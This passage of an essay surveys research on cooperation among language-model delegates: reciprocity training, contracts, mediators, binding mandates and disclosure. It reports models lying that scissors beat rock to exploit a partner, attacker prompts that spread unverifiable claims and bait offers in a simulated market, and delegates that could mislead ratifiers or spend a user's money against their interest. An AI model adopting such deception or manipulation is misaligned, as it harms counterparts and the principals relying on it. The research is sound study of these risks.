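In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tried to train reciprocity into models. They first found that ordinary reinforcement learning made models from several families greedy when each agent learned to maximize its own reward against a copy of itself.

They then adapted a method called Advantage Alignment. An action's *advantage* is how much better it turns out than expected. Ordinary training strengthens actions that have a positive advantage for the agent itself. Advantage Alignment adds a second term, which in simplified form gives

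training signal = own advantage + β × own recent advantages × other agent's advantage

Here β sets the weight of the second term. If the agent has been doing well, this term reinforces actions that help the other agent. If the agent has been doing badly, the term's sign reverses and it reinforces actions that hurt the other agent.

Piche and colleagues used three games. The first was a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the water game. In the second, agents divided hats, books and balls with publicly known values. In the third, Trust-and-Split, two agents divided coins. Each agent had a private rock-paper-scissors hand, and the two hands determined which agent valued the coins at 10 each and which valued them at 1. The agents exchanged messages and then claimed coins. Their combined payoff was highest when they revealed their hands honestly and gave all the coins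 to the agent that valued them more.

For comparison, the researchers trained some agents on their own reward alone and others on the sum of both agents' rewards. The agents trained on the sum are the closest to impartial delegates. The average rewards per round in Trust-and-Split were:

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed-reward with summed-reward | 49.9 | 49.9 | 99.8 |
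| Greedy with greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 | 55.0 |
| Reciprocal with reciprocal | 41.6 | 41.6 | 83.2 |
| Summed-reward with greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 | 68.1 |
| Reciprocal with greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 | 56.2 |
| Reciprocal with summed-reward | 44.9 | 37.1 | 82.0 |

The summed-reward agents did very badly against greedy ones, while the reciprocal agents lost little. But the total reward was higher with the summed-reward agents (68.1 compared with 56.2). If a greedy counterpart can't change, unconditional generosity only concedes value to it, while retaliation destroys value.

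The case for reciprocity depends on counterparts that learn. Piche and colleagues trained new agents to maximize their own reward against a fixed reciprocal agent, and they learned to cooperate. An agent trained the same way against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort, learned to exploit that model, sometimes by insisting that scissors beat rock.

Reciprocal agents also took advantage of generous ones (last row of the table). The training is unreliable, since two of the eight runs produced greedy agents and the method failed on a model from another family. The method also needs access to the other agent's rewards during training, though not afterwards.

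### Contracts and mediators

Reciprocity works only if the parties expect to meet again, but contracts and mediators can work in a single encounter. In the water game, the two states could sign a contract under which a state that overdraws pays the other 1.5. A state that overdrew alone would then get 1.5 instead of 3, which is less than the 2 it would get if both held back.

Alternatively, a mediator could operate the gates under a published rule. If both states hand over control, it chooses restraint for both. If only one does, it overdraws for that state. A state then never does worse by joining than by overdrawing independently, and each gets 2 if both join.

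These arrangements do not require either state to care about the other. A mediator also retaliates where an impartial delegate would be reluctant to. But as with the penalty for lying, a fine paid to the other state does little to restrain the impartial delegate.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared such mechanisms across four games:

- a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the water game
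- a traveler's dilemma with numbers from 2 to 5
- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns. Both get 10 if they cooperate, but an investor whose partner keeps everything gets 0 and the partner gets 20
- a public goods game for three players, in which a contribution costs its giver 1 and returns 0.5 to every player.

The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The researchers told each model to maximize its own points. Under repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. Under reputation, players changed partners every round but saw records of past play. For mediation and contracts, each model proposed a design and the players voted on which to use.

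The scores below average the four games, with 0 for universal defection and 1 for universal cooperation. The last column shows the result of a simulation in which models that earned more became more common:

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, with partners' earlier partners | 0.227 | Not applicable |
| Reputation, with partners' own records only | 0.321 | Not applicable |
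| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, the newer models nearly always defected. Only GPT-4o often cooperated, and selection eliminated it. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection favored cooperation. The models mostly gave self-interest as the reason for their choices. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde calls the mechanisms "morality-agnostic" because they don't require players to care about each other.

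Cooperation fell sharply when the models changed partners. When they could see their partners' records, the models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. They defected 80–100% of the time against partners who had just defected. A defection is hard to interpret because the partner may have been greedy or punishing someone else's greed. Also showing the records of the partner's earlier partners made the results worse, even though it should help to distinguish the two. An impartial delegate with many counterparts faces the same problem. If it punishes defectors, it may look selfish to its next partner, and if it never does, it leaves the burden of punishment to others.

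Tewolde suggests that contracts may work better because they state the changed incentives explicitly, and warns that other versions of these mechanisms might rank differently. Cooperation can also harm outsiders. The two river states could sign an enforceable contract that leaves the fishing villages without water.

Contracts don't guarantee good terms. Claude scored 0.557 under contracts, while Gemini without reasoning scored 1.138, more than it would have got from universal cooperation without payments. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in these games. An impartial delegate could similarly agree to a contract that ensures cooperation but gives the partisan most of the gains.

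### What a contract leaves out

Whether a contract helps can depend on its form. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of identical models cross a board of colored squares, giving up a chip of the matching color for each move. The models could promise to supply chips for each other's moves, but could break those promises. Contracts enforced by a program raised the joint score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where only one player needed help, that player's score rose by 68%, while the stronger player's did not change significantly.

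Contracts left in ordinary language for another model to interpret did worse than no contract at all. On boards where both players needed help, both finished in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a program-enforced contract, and 46% with an ordinary-language one. Players often treated the ordinary-language agreement as sufficient and refused the further trades they needed.

Even a precise contract can cover only what someone can verify. A water treaty can specify how much water the upstream state releases, but perhaps not how carefully its engineers time each release. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a contract cannot distinguish situations that call for different actions, self-interested agents may suffer a welfare loss that no contract limited to the same distinctions can remove.

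They tested this with language models in a prisoner's dilemma with hidden effort. On a 100-point measure of efficiency, selfish agents averaged 0 without a contract and 39 with an enforced one. Agents told to maximize the group's total averaged 99.5 without any contract. Concern for others can therefore achieve what a contract leaves out, but in these tests every agent in a game had the same concern. Huang and colleagues warn that a single defector can cause cooperation to collapse and gain more than the others, which is close to exploitation in the full sense. They suggest that agents could check one another's code for prosocial instructions before cooperating.

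### A marketplace under attack

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tested mechanisms against hostile agents. Eighteen DeepSeek-V3 agents each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. In any trade, an agent could take the other side's goods without delivering its own. Over 200 rounds, the researchers added 16 simple programs that always cheated, until these made up nearly half the market.

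Mediation gave honest agents the highest cumulative utility (1,556, compared with 1,209 without a mechanism). Allowing agents to drop trading partners (1,352) and having a regulator impose automatic fines (1,288) also helped. Contracts (1,130) and reputation scores (1,105) did worse than no mechanism. A complaints procedure (852) and punishment at the punisher's own expense (685) did worst.

The mediator charged nothing and guaranteed that both sides delivered. With contracts, agents had to propose, review and sign terms for each deal, and the market completed only 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 without a mechanism. The delay from agreeing on terms for every deal probably explains much of the difference from CoopEval, where players needed to agree on only one contract before a game. Agents also breached 21% of the contracts that came due.

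Ng and Shen then replaced the simple cheats with language models and tried six successive prompts for attacking the mediated market. Under the most damaging prompt, the models told honest agents true facts about a partner's trades, then added claims about the partner's motives that nobody could check. They also flooded the honest agents with bait offers. Honest agents' utility fell by 13.3%, but the market did not collapse.

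Each result comes from a single run. The first attack prompt raised honest agents' utility by 14%, so a difference of this size could be chance. The mediator guaranteed only that the parties kept to their terms, so an impartial delegate that agreed to bad terms would still have received them.

### Mediating the choice of delegates

A mediator could also intervene earlier, when each side chooses its delegate. In the emissions example, a self-interested government does better with a partisan delegate, whatever the other side sends. But each country gets 40.0 if both send impartial delegates and 38.9 if both send partisan ones.

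Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, propose mediating this choice. A mediator could ban some kinds of agents, subsidize others, recommend combinations, or control what each side knows. Using data on bargaining between 13 language models, they calculated which models two self-interested parties would choose. Limiting both to a selection of Gemini models would raise total welfare by about 11%. Recommending pairs of models, and giving parties vouchers if both followed the advice, would raise it by about 30%. The vouchers would cost about 10% of the original welfare.

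The main objection is that someone has to control the mediator. A platform that decides which delegates may negotiate has more power than any one delegate, and it may profit from selling the models it recommends. A well-meaning mediator could still make mistakes. If Madmon and Tennenholtz had left one older Gemini model on the approved list, the parties could have settled on a pair that produced less welfare than they would have had without mediation.

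The mediator could also override the parties. In one of Madmon and Tennenholtz's invented examples, banning a market-price tool raises the total payoff from 7.80 to 8.47 but lowers one party's payoff from 3.90 to 3.85. They acknowledge that mediation can be unfair or stifle innovation, and suggest that a mediator could be required to leave no party worse off. The parties could appoint the mediator jointly, as states elect a conference chair, but a company that owns the platform may have no reason to let them.

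### Limits on the impartial delegate

A principal can also protect itself without the other side's cooperation by giving its delegate a binding mandate. Suppose the downstream government forbids its delegate to accept less than 40% of the pie in the square-root example, and the upstream government knows this. By our calculation, the partisan's share then falls from 85% to 60%, and total welfare rises from 1.307 to 1.407, close to the maximum of 1.414, although the delegate's objective has not changed. But if both governments demanded more than half, no deal would be possible.

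Wyse and colleagues argue that an agent acting for someone must put that person's interests first unless told otherwise. In their example, an agent with access to its user's bank account should not give the money to charity just because this would do more good. A spending limit in the agent's mandate can prevent this. The mandate can also forbid lies and secret approaches to the other side's officials, which protects the counterpart as well.

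Ratification gives each principal another chance to refuse, as in treaty making, but it offers little protection if the delegate has misled the people who ratify. It is safer when combined with a rule that the delegate has no power to act alone. If a treaty covers the gates of a dam, for example, the system that operates them could require both states' approval before the delegate changes a water release. Such a limit can leave necessary work undone, as in the coding experiment by Choudhury and colleagues, and could delay an urgent release during a flood.

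### How much to disclose

Disclosing the delegate's objective can build trust. The upstream state has more reason to share its flood data if it knows that the delegate gives the state's welfare equal weight. Disclosure can also make generosity more effective. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models people who commit to cooperating by using an AI system constrained to cooperate. The commitment binds them whether or not opponents observe it, but it can win extra cooperation only from opponents who do, so the benefit shrinks when opponents cannot always tell which system they face.

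But disclosure also lets a partisan learn how much it can demand, which is up to 85% of the pie in the square-root example. Transparency may also help an adversary in a larger group. *When Transparency Backfires* (2026) studies groups of language models whose leaders can punish members and receive payments from them. In groups with an adversary, estimated excess welfare losses were larger under transparency, whether leaders pursued their own payoff or the group's. This evidence is indirect because the groups were not pairs of delegates negotiating a deal.

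Keeping the delegate's objective secret is unreliable, because trial offers may reveal it anyway, and a delegate that hides its aims has a weaker claim to honest information from others. The principal can reduce the tension by disclosing the delegate's limits along with its objective. A partisan that knows both the impartial objective and the 40% minimum can get at most 60%. Sending a partly partisan delegate or adopting a surrogate goal also works only if the other side knows about it and believes it.

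Because the remedies address different failures, a principal will usually need more than one:

| Remedy | Against exploitation | Against overriding | Main requirement or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity, including training for it | Makes repeated defection unprofitable | Little protection | Needs repeated dealings; retaliation lowers welfare |
| Contracts | Deter breaches, but not unfair terms | Weak, because fines may not deter an impartial delegate | Conduct must be verifiable; negotiation takes time |
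| Mediators | Prevent cheating on agreed terms | Some protection if joining is voluntary | Both sides must trust the mediator |
| Mediated choice of delegates | Can prevent partisans from facing impartial delegates | Can exclude deceptive delegates, but the mediator may override the parties | Someone must control the mediator |
| Binding mandate | Sets a point at which the delegate refuses | Can forbid deception and secret approaches | May prevent worthwhile deals |
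| Ratification | Lets the principal reject a poor deal | Lets each party refuse, unless the delegate has misled it | Causes delay |
| Disclosure of the objective | Invites larger demands unless the limits are also known | Helps others judge the delegate's advice | Others must be able to verify it |
| No power to act alone | Little protection | Prevents action without consent, but not deception | May block urgent action |
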